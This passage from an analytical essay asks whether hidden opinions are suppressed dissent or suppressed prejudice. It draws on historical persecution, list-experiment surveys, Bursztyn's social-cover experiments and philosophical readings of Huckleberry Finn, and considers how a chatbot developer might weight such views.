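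By the end of the century, it had become riskier to support segregation than to oppose it. In December 2002 Trent Lott, who led the Republicans in the Senate, said that the country would have been better off if Thurmond had won in 1948. Within weeks he lost his leadership post for praising a campaign that Thurmond had run openly. In national surveys, the share of whites who said that Black and white children should attend the same schools rose from 30 per cent in 1942 to 90 per cent in 1984. Nobody can tell from these surveys how much of the change was in people's beliefs and how much was in what they were willing to tell an interviewer.

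Sniderman and Tetlock doubted that social pressure had silenced many racists by the 1980s. They were criticising researchers who thought that white Americans had learned to express prejudice only indirectly, and they argued that many bigots feel no shame because they regard their beliefs as facts. They had a point, but someone who believes he is stating a fact may still keep quiet for fear of losing his job. More recently, *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) found that people in the Pittsburgh area were less willing to support an anti-immigrant group when they expected others to see it. The difference vanished among participants who had been reminded of Donald Trump's local victory. Hostility to immigrants is not the same as support for segregation, but here too people's willingness to express a prejudice publicly depended on how popular it seemed.

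Although the norm has reversed, Americans still underestimate one another's support for diversity (Isenberg and Brauer 2024). Around 82 per cent of participants agreed with statements in favour of it, while the average guess was 55 per cent, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. People also overestimated agreement with statements against diversity. Opposing diversity is not always racist, but if people misjudge racism in the same way, then racists today probably seem more numerous than they are. They would then be keeping quiet mainly because of the size of the sanction, rather than because their view seems rare. That fits poorly with Farrell's suggestion that before 2016 racists underestimated how many people shared their views.

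### What the four cases have in common

| View | Sanction, and who imposed it | How rare it seemed | What its holders feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolitionism, United States, 1830s to 1850s | Prison, whipping or death under state laws; killing and arson by mobs; dismissal by employers | Rare, and among white people it was | Violence, prison, loss of work; for enslaved people, sale or the whip |
| Atheism, Scotland and France, around 1700 | Death, imposed by courts with the support of churches | Rare to atheists themselves, common to some clergy | Execution, betrayal by friends |
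| Support for gay rights, United States, 1950s | Dismissal and postal censorship by the federal government; suspicion from colleagues | Rare, and it was | Loss of work, exposure as gay |
| Racism, United States, since about 1970 | Loss of office, work or friends, imposed by private people and institutions | Probably less rare than it was | Disgrace, loss of work |
| **Verdict** | **Very different** | **Different, but not by the worth of the view** | **Overlapping: most feared for their standing or work, some for their lives** |

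Apparent rarity is the weakest part of the historical premise, because it is not clear that racism today seems rarer than it is. This difference is a poor reason to favour any view whose holders underestimate their own numbers, as opponents of segregation did in 1968, because who makes that error depends on which side is loudest locally. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes a 1972 study of Vassar College, then strongly liberal, where students thought their peers were more liberal than those peers actually were. The criterion would have favoured the less liberal students' opinions there, whatever their merit.

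The sanctions seem a more promising way to tell dissent from prejudice. Courts and mobs killed people for abolitionism and atheism, while Lott kept his seat in the Senate. A developer might give extra weight to any view that people hide for fear of death or prison, or that the state punishes. In these four cases, that rule would have picked out dissent nearly every time.

The comparison is unfair, though, because it sets dissent under harsh governments against prejudice under a mild one. When Scotland hanged Aikenhead, it also hanged people for theft, while the United States in 2002 did not execute anyone for an opinion. To separate the worth of a view from the harshness of the government, we need cases of both harsh and free governments punishing prejudice, and both exist. In 1931 Stalin told an American news agency that active antisemites faced the death penalty under Soviet law. He was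 speaking for foreign readers, and later persecuted Jews himself, but his government threatened bigots and democrats with the same punishments.

Free countries also imprison people for racist speech. German law allows up to five years in prison for publicly denying or playing down the Holocaust. In 2006 an Austrian court sentenced the British writer David Irving to three years for denying it in speeches he had given in 1989. The United States constitution protects the same speeches. In the 1830s a printer could lawfully sell an antislavery pamphlet in Boston that could get its distributor whipped in North Carolina. The speeches and the pamphlet had the same worth whether or not they were legal. The state-punishment rule would give extra weight to Holocaust denial in Vienna but not in Boston, and it would not have applied to Lovejoy, because his killers broke the law.

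During the dispute over antislavery mail, one proposal was to ban from the post whatever the receiving state prohibited. A House committee's minority report, included in Gillman and colleagues' documents, objected that one state might then ban Catholic teaching and another Protestant teaching, and Congress would have to enforce both bans. A developer who treated punishment as evidence of a view's worth would make the same mistake in reverse, by using each government's list of forbidden opinions to decide what deserved a hearing.

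The severity of punishment may still help distinguish hidden dissent from hidden prejudice if one knows which government is punishing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a dictatorship 60 per cent of people hiding dissent fear prison, compared with 20 per cent of people hiding prejudice, and that in a democracy with laws against racist speech the figures are 2 per cent and 10 per cent. By Bayes' rule, learning that someone fears prison triples the odds that they are hiding dissent rather than prejudice in the first country and divides those odds by five in the second. A developer could use an index of press freedom to tell the two kinds of country apart without judging any particular view. The index would be a reasonable guide to where to look for silenced dissent, but it would reveal little about which views people there are hiding.

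Vojislav Šešelj shows why. In 1984 a court in communist Yugoslavia imprisoned him over an unpublished manuscript that proposed redrawing the country's republics, and intellectuals in Belgrade defended him as a dissident. This was severe punishment by an undemocratic state for a private political view. In 2018 United Nations judges convicted him of crimes against humanity for a 1992 speech that incited the persecution and expulsion of Croats.

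## What experiments find when hidden views are measured or made safer to voice

Historical records show what people risked by speaking, but rarely how many kept quiet. Survey researchers can estimate how many people hide a view today, and economists have run experiments in which they made a view safer to voice and counted how many more people voiced it. A few of these studies cover both sides of one dispute in the same country at the same time, which was not possible with the historical cases.

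### How a veiled question works

A veiled question lets researchers estimate how many people in a group hold a view without revealing any one person's answer. The usual version is the list experiment, also called the unmatched count or item count technique. The researcher randomly divides participants into two groups. People in the first group read a few harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. People in the second group do the same, but their list also includes a sensitive statement. Because the groups are random, both should agree with about the same number of harmless statements on average, so any further difference between the averages comes from the sensitive statement.

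Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 people. The first group reads four harmless statements and reports an average of 1.90. The second reads five and reports an average of 2.15. Then

share holding the view = 2.15 − 1.90 = 0.25, or 25 per cent

If only 15 per cent of similar people admit to the view when asked directly, then 10 per cent of the population is hiding it, or 40 per cent of those who hold it. Someone in the second group who answered "three" has not revealed whether she holds the view, since any three of the five statements could be true of her. Only an answer of "none" or "five" would reveal it. Researchers try to prevent those answers by choosing harmless statements that are seldom all true or all false of the same person.

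This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If people's counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the 25 per cent in the example has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. A direct question put to all 2,000 people would have a margin of less than 2 points. The psychologist Azim Shariff calls the technique "very hungry for participants" in the Templeton Foundation's *Want to find out the prevalence of atheism?*

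So a veiled question can be honest and still do worse than a direct one. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, treat the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. The usual way to combine the two is

typical error² = bias² + standard error²

If everyone counts honestly, the veiled question in the example has no bias and a standard error of about 4.5 points. The direct question has a standard error of about 0.8 points, plus a bias equal to the share of people who hide the view. The two questions have the same total error when that share is about 4.4 points. If fewer people hide it, the direct question will usually come closer to the truth.

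Carelessness causes a different problem. Someone who clicks at random reports an average of two statements from a list of four, and two and a half from a list of five. Half of all such people therefore seem to hold the sensitive view, whatever it is. A plain yes-or-no question is easier to answer properly, so some people may be careless only with the lists. If a tenth of participants answered the lists at random, and 15 per cent of the population held the view and admitted it freely, the veiled estimate would be 18.5 per cent. The researcher would then report 3.5 points of hiding that did not exist.

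### Hidden identities and hidden disapproval

Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2013), in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment*, used veiled questions to study both hidden sexuality and hidden prejudice against gay people. In November 2012 they recruited 2,516 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them answered anonymously on their own computers. Half directly answered eight questions about their sexuality and their views of gay people. The other half answered through lists, one of which included harmless statements about remembering the Challenger space shuttle disaster and playing a lot of video games as a child.

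Most of the sensitive answers became more common under the veiled method, even though the direct answers came from a private, anonymous, computerised questionnaire, which survey researchers regard as best practice. The last column below divides the increase by the veiled figure to estimate what share of the people who held a view or identity had hidden it.

| Answer | Asked directly | Veiled | Change in points, with 95% margin | Holders who hid it |
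|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is not heterosexual | 11.3% | 18.6% | +7.3 (± 7.0) | 39% |
| Has had a same-sex sexual experience | 17.2% | 27.4% | +10.1 (± 7.5) | 37% |
| Is attracted to the same sex | 13.9% | 15.3% | +1.3 (± 7.1) | 9% |
| Would not be happy with an openly gay manager | 16.2% | 27.0% | +10.8 (± 7.4) | 40% |
| Thinks hiring discrimination should not be illegal | 14.4% | 24.7% | +10.3 (± 6.5) | 42% |
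| Opposes adoption by gay couples | 12.9% | 18.8% | +5.9 (± 6.7) | 31% |
| Opposes legal same-sex marriage | 18.8% | 23.0% | +4.2 (± 6.2) | 18% |
| Thinks gay people can choose to change | 22.2% | 15.2% | −7.0 (± 6.9) | – |

In relative terms, the veil raised reports of a non-heterosexual identity by 65 per cent, disapproval of a gay manager by 67 per cent and acceptance of hiring discrimination by 71 per cent. These percentages are large because the direct figures were low. The absolute increases were between 7 and 11 percentage points, and the smallest could be close to zero.

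Coffman and colleagues conclude that Americans in 2012 faced two norms at once, one against being openly gay and one against openly disapproving of gay people. When the survey concealed individual answers, the share of Christians in the sample who said they were not heterosexual rose from 8 to 21 per cent. The share of Christians who would be unhappy with a gay manager also rose, by 13 points, and the share who would allow hiring discrimination rose by 17 or 18 points. Among people with no religion, the share who said they were not heterosexual hardly changed. Many Christians seem to have been hiding that they were gay, and many others that they disapproved of gay people, presumably with different listeners in mind.

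Political groups differed too. Among Democrats, opposition to same-sex marriage rose from 10 to 20 per cent when answers were veiled. Among Republicans it rose from 48 to 54 per cent, a change that could easily be chance, as one would expect if Republicans could voice that opposition without much trouble. But Republicans do seem to have hidden their unhappiness with having a gay manager, which rose from 35 to 67 per cent, although the sample included only 400 Republicans and the margin of error on that increase is about 20 points.

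It is odd that anyone hid anything in an anonymous survey. Some participants may not have believed it was anonymous, since Mechanical Turk pays people through accounts, and others may give the respectable answer out of habit. The lists themselves could also cause part of the effect. In the published version of the paper, Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017) tested this by using the same method on eight items that nobody has reason to hide, and seven showed no significant effect. Lists are therefore unlikely to inflate every answer, though they could still inflate answers to particular questions.

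The sample was not representative of Americans, so none of the veiled figures is a national estimate. The median age was 26, and 46 per cent of participants were Democrats and 43 per cent had no religion. Coffman and colleagues point out that underrepresented groups, such as older people and Christians, generally hid more, so the real amount of hiding may have been larger.

A bigger limitation for the sameness argument is that the study compares a hidden identity with a hidden attitude. Like the gay clerk in the State Department, someone who hides the identity may hold no dissenting view. None of the questions was designed to detect hidden support for gay rights. The closest evidence is in the last row of the table, where fewer people said behind the veil that gay people could choose to change. Some participants may have privately thought that sexual orientation was not a choice but felt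 they ought to say otherwise. That would be surprising in such a young and liberal sample, and with eight questions, one borderline result could well be chance.

### Studies that found less hiding, or none

In 2013, only a year later, Jeffrey Lax, Justin Phillips and Alissa Stollwerk put a list experiment about same-sex marriage into a national survey. Their results, published in 2016, showed no overall sign that people were hiding opposition, which fits the small and uncertain change that Coffman and colleagues found on marriage. But Lax and his colleagues also ran a list experiment on whether laws against employment discrimination should cover sexual orientation, and again found no overall hiding. On that subject the two studies conflict, possibly because of differences in their samples or wording. Given the conflict, the 71 per cent increase should not be treated as a settled fact about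 Americans.

Lax and his colleagues suggested that if people misreport their views on same-sex marriage, they do so in both directions. A list experiment can detect only the net difference between the two. Suppose 6 per cent of the population privately oppose same-sex marriage but say they support it, because they work in liberal offices, and another 6 per cent privately support it but say they oppose it, because they belong to conservative churches. The list experiment and the direct question would then give the same figure. A null result is therefore compatible with a good deal of hidden dissent and an equal amount of hidden prejudice. To find either, researchers would have to know in advance which groups face which pressure and measure each group separately.

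Atheism is another comparison, in which the hidden view is a conviction. *How Many Atheists Are There?* (Gervais and Najle, 2017) used lists to ask two nationally representative samples of 2,000 American adults about belief in God. Telephone polls had put atheists at between 3 and 11 per cent of the population, but the paper's best estimate was 26 per cent. According to the Why Evolution Is True blog post *How many atheists are there in the U.S.?* (2019), plausible values ranged from 13 to 39 per cent, and 17 per cent of participants said they did not believe in God when asked directly online. On the best estimate, the direct question therefore missed about 9 points, or a third of all atheists.

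The wording seems to have affected the estimate of atheists a good deal. In the first sample, people counted the statements that were not true of them, including "I believe in God", and the estimate was 32 per cent. In the second, they counted the statements that were true of them, including "I do not believe in God", and the estimate fell to 20 per cent. One of the blog's readers suggested that a person who is unsure about God might reject both statements, and would then count as an atheist only in the first version. If so, some of the people counted as hidden atheists were agnostics.

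Gervais and Najle also included a statement that nobody should accept, namely that they did not believe 2 + 2 was less than 13. The method estimated that 34 per cent of participants accepted it, a result Gervais and Najle called their most damning. The double negative must have confused many people. Random clicking alone is an unlikely cause, because about two thirds of the sample would have had to click at random to produce that figure. The method did much better in a second check, estimating that almost exactly 100 per cent of people who openly called themselves atheists were atheists, compared with 13 per cent of everyone else. Gervais and Najle thought the telephone polls' 11 per cent was probably untenable, but they did not want anyone to accept 26 per cent uncritically either.

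Two surveys from 2006 produced similar figures and a similar reason for caution. Jackman, in *Social Desirability of Belief in God*, estimated from list experiments that 30 per cent of one sample and 27 per cent of the other did not believe in God. Other participants in the same surveys received a list that included believing in God, and the estimates for believers were 87 and 83 per cent. The estimates for atheists and believers therefore add up to 117 per cent in the first sample and 110 per cent in the second. Chance could explain the excess, since both ranges of error include 100 per cent. If it was not chance, at least one of the two estimates in each sample was too high, and there may be fewer hidden atheists than the results suggest.

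Taken alone, these studies would probably give readers an exaggerated idea of how common and how large hiding is. Blair and colleagues collected the list experiments of the previous thirty years, including unpublished ones, and compared their results with answers to direct questions. According to PoliSciData, a political science website that summarises the review, the bias was often less than 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible. (A later note, *Errata*, corrects ten numbers in the review's text but doesn't change its conclusions.) The increases for gay identity, disapproval of gay managers and atheism are at the upper end of what researchers usually find. Studies that find a lot of hiding also tend to be better known than those that find none.

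The review's explanation of when people misreport supports the second premise of the sameness argument. Respondents hide an answer when they have someone in mind who might learn of it, believe that this person prefers a different answer, and expect to be worse off for disappointing them. The explanation does not depend on whether the hidden answer is right. The person they have in mind may not exist. For example, Afrobarometer asks respondents who they think sent the interviewer, according to the review's *Supplementary Materials*, and someone who believes it was the government has reason to speak well of the president.

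### Making a view seem more common

Veiled questions estimate how much people hide their views, but they don't make those views safer to state in public. Other experiments do. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn and colleagues did this by changing how common a view seemed. They recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area between August and October 2018. Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 election and Hillary Clinton had won the county, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that he had won locally and others that she had.

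The researchers then offered each participant extra money for authorising a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. The researchers would pay for the donation, so anyone who refused was giving up money to avoid supporting the group. They told all participants that a website would show the donation decisions to others from the area. They promised half the participants that their own decision would stay anonymous, and led the other half to think it would not.

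The news of Trump's win closed the gap between public and private support by raising public donations, while private donations stayed the same. So the news does not seem to have made participants more hostile to immigration. It raised p in the speaking rule, their estimate of how many people around them agreed.

An experiment in Saudi Arabia also changed people's beliefs about how many others held a view, though the view was very different. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, who published it in 2020, gathered about 500 young married men in Riyadh in groups from the same neighbourhoods. In private, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but roughly three quarters underestimated how many others in the room agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true figure. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing up his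 wife for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Of the men who were told the figure, 32 per cent signed up their wives, compared with 23 per cent of those who were not.

Believing that others agreed led more people in Pittsburgh to support an anti-immigration group publicly, and more men in Riyadh to help their wives look for work. The Pittsburgh result is easier to interpret because the private donations let researchers check whether people had changed their minds. Some of the Saudi men may have taken their neighbours' opinion as a reason to think that women's work was good, in which case the information changed their private preference as well as making it easier to act on.

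The apparent popularity of a view can also affect how listeners treat the person who voices it. Bursztyn and colleagues asked about 1,800 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone from the earlier experiment who had donated to the anti-immigration group. The Democrats gave significantly more when they knew both that the donation had been public and that Trump had won in the donor's area. They did not give more if the donation had been private or if Clinton had won. The researchers' explanation is that the Democrats saw a public donation in a Trump-voting area as weaker evidence of what the donor really thought, because he might have been trying to please his neighbours.

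But listeners are not always more lenient towards a common view. Earlier research had suggested that people distrust atheists less after learning how many there are, and Gervais and Najle hoped that better figures would promote tolerance. Three attempts to repeat that result, published in 2025, found that learning how common atheists are did not reduce prejudice. Accurate figures might still encourage atheists to speak by raising p, even if they don't lower the sanction s.

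### Giving speakers a reason to point to

In *Justifying Dissent*, Bursztyn and colleagues gave people social cover for expressing a view without changing how popular the view was. They ran one experiment with liberals and one with conservatives, and the two are similar enough to compare.

The liberals, who were Democrats and independents, connected their Twitter accounts to the survey and read a Washington Post article by a Princeton criminologist, who argued that putting more police on the streets reduces violent crime. Those who then joined a campaign against defunding the police could schedule a tweet about it that linked to the article. One version of the tweet said that the participant had seen the article before joining, and the other said after. Both were true, because the researchers had shown everyone the article twice, but only the "before" version let readers think that the article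 had persuaded the participant.

The word "before" raised the share who agreed to post the tweet from 55 to 66 per cent, among 1,058 people in two rounds a year apart. No tweets were posted, because the researchers had promised to post them only once they had participants from every county in the country, and they deliberately recruited too few people for that. To check that people did not just prefer the word "before", the researchers repeated the test with campaigns to save the Amazon rainforest and to abolish daylight saving time, for which few supporters expected backlash. The wording made no significant difference in those tests.

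The conservatives, who were Republicans and independents, watched a 30-second clip in which the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson argued that illegal immigrants commit more violent crime than citizens. Of these, 508 joined a campaign to immediately deport all illegal Mexican immigrants. When asked to post a tweet about the campaign, 64 per cent agreed if it said they had received the link to the clip before joining, compared with 47 per cent if it said they had received the link after joining.

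Separate groups of Democrats and independents then judged people who had agreed to post. They could deny the poster a $1 bonus at no cost to themselves, and they guessed whether he had donated to a charity whose cause they might suspect him of disliking.

| | Opposing police defunding | Supporting deportation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to post without cover | 55% | 47% |
| Agreed to post with cover | 66% | 64% |
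| Judges who denied the bonus, without cover | 47% | 80% |
| Judges who denied the bonus, with cover | 40% | 74% |
| Judges who thought the poster had donated, without cover | 27% | 9% |
| Judges who thought the poster had donated, with cover | 35% | 13% |

The charity was the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, in the first case and a relief fund for children at the Mexican border in the second. In both cases, judges thought slightly better of a poster who had cover and punished him slightly less. The drop in punishment was nearly the same, 7 points and 6 points, although the judges started out much more hostile to the deportation campaign. Most of that hostility remained, and three quarters of judges still denied the bonus to a conservative who could cite the clip.

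Bursztyn and colleagues write that dissent includes both speaking out against injustice and victimising protected groups, and that the same mechanism can serve either. They don't label one of the two opinions good and the other bad, which is useful here because people who disagree about policing and immigration can still agree about what the experiments found.

Some evidence suggests that better reasons provide better cover. When the researchers removed the professor's credentials and the reference to strong scientific evidence from the policing tweet, cover raised people's stated willingness to post by 5 points instead of 11, and it reduced punishment by 2 points instead of 7. Both differences could be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, listeners would be responding to how credible a reason looks. Most of the judges apparently didn't open the article, which gave the same credentials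 and evidence in both versions. A weak argument from a source the audience trusts could provide more cover than a strong argument from one it distrusts.

The main limitation is that the participants selected themselves. Only 523 of the 1,122 liberals in the first round, and 508 of the 1,130 conservatives, reached the stage where they could post. They had all connected their accounts and joined a political campaign, so they were probably bolder or more committed than most people who share their views. Social cover might help timid people more than it helped these participants, or it might not be enough to get timid people to post.

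### Whether one side hides more than the other

These experiments give good support to the fourth premise of the sameness argument. Learning how many others agreed made people more willing to express both opposition to immigration and support for women working. Social cover did the same for a view that liberals punish in other liberals and for one they punish in conservatives. A developer who saw only that more people voiced an opinion after such a change could not tell whether the opinion was dissent or prejudice.

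The argument also depends on features of concealment being about equally common in hidden dissent and hidden prejudice, and the data for this are much weaker. In Coffman and colleagues' survey, an estimated 39 per cent of people who were not heterosexual hid this when asked directly, and an estimated 40 per cent of people who would dislike having a gay manager hid that. If these figures were exact, and the first group stood for dissent and the second for prejudice, then by Bayes' rule, learning that someone had hidden a view from a direct question would multiply the odds that it was dissent rather than prejudice by 39/40. The developer would learn practically nothing about which it was.

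The margins of error are wide, though. The proportion who hid their identity could be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent, and the proportion who hid their disapproval anywhere from 17 to 53 per cent. One kind of hiding might be three times as common as the other without this survey detecting the difference. If the true increases were 7.3 and 10.8 points, researchers would need roughly 20,000 participants, about eight times as many as Coffman and colleagues had, to be reasonably confident that the two differed.

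The social cover experiments have the same problem. Cover raised posting by 11 points among the liberals and 17 among the conservatives. The 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could be zero. Even if it were real, we couldn't tell what caused it, because the two experiments used different arguments from different sources and each group had different followers to worry about. For example, a Republican with mostly Republican followers risks less by calling for deportations than a Democrat with mostly Democratic followers does by defending the police, regardless of the merits of either opinion.

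The studies also contain little about what people feared. Coffman and colleagues never asked why participants hid their answers. Bursztyn and colleagues did ask 402 Democrats, but not the conservatives, to explain why they would rather post the policing tweet with the article or without it. A fifth of the Democrats mentioned, in their own words, that the article would show readers why they had joined, and one person worried about public shaming.

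## Whether the reason for hiding tells them apart

When psychologists have asked people why they hold back their prejudice, many have said they think prejudice is wrong. For example, a white manager might notice that he warms more quickly to white applicants and keep quiet about it because he dislikes this about himself. He would hate anyone to act on it. Jean Meslier, the atheist priest, hid his views out of fear. He was not ashamed of them, though he may have been ashamed of his sermons. A developer could therefore sort hidden views by motive, counting those that people hide from fear of others and setting aside those they hide from shame or guilt.

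Relying on the reason for hiding is attractive because the person who holds the view judges it, so the developer need not decide who is right about religion or race. The manager has already examined his bias and rejected it, so a chatbot that learned it from his ratings would be following a preference he doesn't want anyone to follow.

The speaking rule also separates fear from shame, since fear is part of s, the sanction, and shame is part of e, the satisfaction of speaking one's mind. Someone who would be ashamed to voice a feeling has a negative e and keeps quiet even when s is zero. A believable promise of anonymity should therefore get people to speak if they were silent out of fear, but not if they were silent out of shame.

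### Internal and external motivation

In 1998 the psychologists Ashby Plant and Patricia Devine published two short questionnaires about why people try to respond without prejudice. On the internal scale, respondents report, for example, whether being unprejudiced towards Black people is important to their idea of themselves. On the external scale, they report whether they hide negative thoughts about Black people to avoid bad reactions from others. Scores on the two scales were only weakly related, so a person can have both reasons, only one or neither.

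Plant and Devine asked some students to rate their agreement with stereotypes of Black people anonymously, and others to give their ratings aloud to an experimenter. Students with high external and low internal scores agreed with the stereotypes more in private than in public, as one would expect of people who hide a view out of fear. They also found that people felt guilty when they fell short of their own standards, but threatened when they fell short of other people's. *Prejudice Control and Interracial Relations* (2009), a review of the following decade's research, reports that internally motivated people control their prejudice effectively across situations.

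Christian Crandall and Amy Eshleman's justification-suppression model, published in 2003, includes both motives. As White and Crandall (2022) summarise it, the model starts from genuine prejudice, an unmanaged negative feeling towards a group, which people are motivated to express. Suppression is the attempt to hold that feeling back, whether for external reasons, such as a workplace rule, or internal ones. A justification is anything that lets the person express the feeling without seeming prejudiced. Social cover is a justification aimed at listeners, but in this model people may also need to justify the feeling to themselves.

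Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's theory of aversive racism describes people who need a justification of that second kind. They sincerely believe in racial equality and don't think of themselves as prejudiced, but they feel uneasy around people of other races. The theory predicts that they will discriminate mainly when something other than race could explain their behaviour. In an experiment that Dovidio and Gaertner ran in 1989 and again ten years later, white students assessed an applicant for a campus job. When the qualifications were strong, the students recommended Black and white applicants about equally often. When the qualifications were marginal, they recommended 76 per cent of the white applicants and 45 per cent of the Black applicants with the same file.

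An earlier experiment by Gaertner suggests how easily such a bias escapes notice. Callers with recognisably Black or white accents rang members of the Liberal and Conservative parties in Brooklyn, claimed to have spent their last coin on a wrong number, and asked the person to phone a mechanic for them. Conservatives helped 92 per cent of white callers and 65 per cent of Black callers. Liberals seemed much fairer, at 85 and 75 per cent, but they hung up early on 19 per cent of Black callers and 3 per cent of white callers, compared with 8 and 5 per cent for conservatives. If the helping rates leave out people who had already hung up, the gap in help across all calls was about 22 points among liberals and 28 among conservatives.

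The motive criterion works best for people like these, since they would disown the bias if they were shown it. But they aren't falsifying a preference. They would sincerely vote for equality in a secret ballot, and an anonymous survey would reveal no hidden view. A developer would find their bias in the pattern of their ratings, probably in the close cases.

Other research makes the distinction between fear and shame look less clear. In 2002, Crandall, Eshleman and Laurie O'Brien published seven studies of prejudice and social norms. In one, some students rated how acceptable it was to have negative feelings about each of 105 groups, from blind people to rapists, and other students rated their own feelings about the same groups. The two sets of averages correlated at .96, so the perceived norm accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation in expressed prejudice from group to group. This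 doesn't mean that 92 per cent of anyone's prejudice is conformity, because averages hide differences between individuals, and people may call it acceptable to dislike rapists because they already dislike them. But the other studies, some of which changed the apparent norm, also found that people followed it closely.

Crandall and his colleagues concluded that scales of motivation measure how people adapt to a group's norms more than any personal commitment to reducing prejudice. On their account, a student from a town where everyone tells racist jokes may stop telling them at a university where nobody does, because she wants to fit in. After a few years she finds the jokes disgusting. She would have scored high on external motivation at first and on internal motivation later, and the same social pressure would explain both scores. Plant and Devine's supporters can answer that the later standard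 is her own, since it guides her when she is alone. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the standard is good, because people absorb bad norms in the same way.

### Convinced racists and ashamed dissenters

The criterion's first problem is the racist who feels no shame, like the bigots in Sniderman and Tetlock's account who take their beliefs for facts. Psychologists have since developed a scale of people's motivation to *express* prejudice and tested it in seven studies with more than 6,000 participants. Someone who thinks segregation is right and keeps quiet to protect his job hides his view from fear alone, as Meslier did. Both men would state their views if they could do so anonymously. The participants in Pittsburgh who supported an anti-immigrant group only when they expected nobody to see it would also pass this test.

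Heinrich Himmler is the extreme example of someone who wanted secrecy for something he was proud of. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), quotes the speech in which Himmler told SS generals that exterminating the Jews was a glorious page of German history which nobody would ever write. Bennett believes that Himmler felt sympathy for his victims but overrode it on principle, and that this conflict caused his stomach pains. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, disputes this. Himmler said in the same speech that Germans owed decency only to those of their own blood, and he was already complaining of the pains in 1928, long before he was murdering anyone. There was an inner conflict for a developer to detect only if Bennett is right, and even then Himmler still endorsed the killing.

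The second problem is that dissenters can be ashamed. A gay man who has grown up hearing that homosexuality is a sickness may believe it. Psychologists call this internalised homophobia, and it is common enough to measure. Ilan Meyer's 1995 study of 741 gay men in New York found that those who scored higher on a scale of it were more distressed. A defender of the criterion could fairly reply that these men were ashamed of an identity, and that a man can dislike being gay while firmly believing that nobody should dismiss him for it. The criterion would still count that belief. But people can also be ashamed of a belief. A devout woman who begins to suspect that her church is wrong about gay people may feel the suspicion as a temptation and pray for it to go away. She would describe her situation in much the same words as the manager with the biased first impressions.

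### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is philosophers' standard example of someone who feels guilty about doing right. Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14 from Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near the place where Jim expects to be free, Huck begins to feel terribly guilty, because he has been taught that helping a slave escape is theft, and Jim's owner has never done him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men hunting for runaways stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, finds he can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he despises himself for his weakness.

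Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons, the principles and arguments of his conscience, favor betraying Jim. Huck has only a feeling against it, which makes him go slowly and then feel sick. On this reading, Huck follows his sympathy instead of a bad morality, without ever forming a better one.

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, thinks this gives Huck too little credit. Living with Jim, Huck keeps noticing, without ever thinking about it, that Jim is a person like himself. He even finds himself apologising to Jim. If that is why Huck can't betray Jim, he acts for the reason that makes the act right, even though he believes it is wrong. Arpaly calls doing right against one's own best judgement "inverse akrasia" (akrasia is Greek for weakness of will). She describes Huck as the opposite of people who hold liberal views but cross the road when someone of another race appears, because his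 reactions are more egalitarian than his racist opinions.

Those people closely resemble Gaertner and Dovidio's aversive racists. Both profess a principle, have a gut reaction that conflicts with it, and are ashamed of the reaction when they notice it. Under the motive criterion, the principle counts and the reaction is set aside in both cases. This is right for the liberal who crosses the road, but for Huck it would mean counting his belief in slavery and setting aside his sympathy for Jim. If a developer asked Huck to choose between a chatbot answer that helped a runaway and one that sent him back, and Huck followed his conscience, he would choose the answer that sent the runaway back.

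The criterion's main success was setting aside the manager's bias, which is a feeling. This makes it hard for a defender to use Bennett's reading and argue that Huck has a feeling but no dissenting view, so the criterion hasn't missed any dissent.

Other philosophers doubt that Huck sees as much as Arpaly thinks. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points out that at the end of the novel Huck helps Tom Sawyer torment Jim, who is locked in a cabin. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food and fill the cabin with rats, and Huck shows no concern when Jim's teeth are damaged. Clarke also notes that when Jim talks of stealing his own children out of slavery, Huck sympathises with their owner. These passages weaken the case for trusting Huck's feelings, but they don't support the criterion, which works only if his guilt is a good guide to which of his attitudes are bad.

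Holton gives a reason to think it isn't. He reads Huck's conscience as making him feel guilty whatever he does, and Huck reckons he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. Twain seems to have thought something similar, writing in notes for a lecture tour that "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience". Holton thinks Huck partly recognises that his loyalty to Jim is moral, which would make his shame less complete than either Bennett or Arpaly supposes.

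A fictional boy can't show how common any of this was, but Holton also quotes Twain's memories of his own childhood in Missouri, when he "had no aversion" to slavery. The local newspapers printed nothing against it, and local preachers taught that God approved of it. When he was ten, he saw a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at him. Twain knew that the man had a right to do it, but it seemed somehow wrong to him, though he couldn't have explained why.

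The criterion's results in these cases are mixed:

| Person | Why they hold back | What the criterion does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meslier, the atheist priest | Fear | Counts his atheism | Correct |
| Manager who dislikes his own bias | Shame | Sets the bias aside | Correct |
| Segregationist who is sure he is right | Fear | Counts his segregationism | Reversed |
| Believer ashamed of doubting her church's teaching on gay people | Shame | Sets her doubt aside | Reversed |
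| Huck | Guilt | Sets aside his loyalty to Jim and counts his belief in slavery | Reversed |

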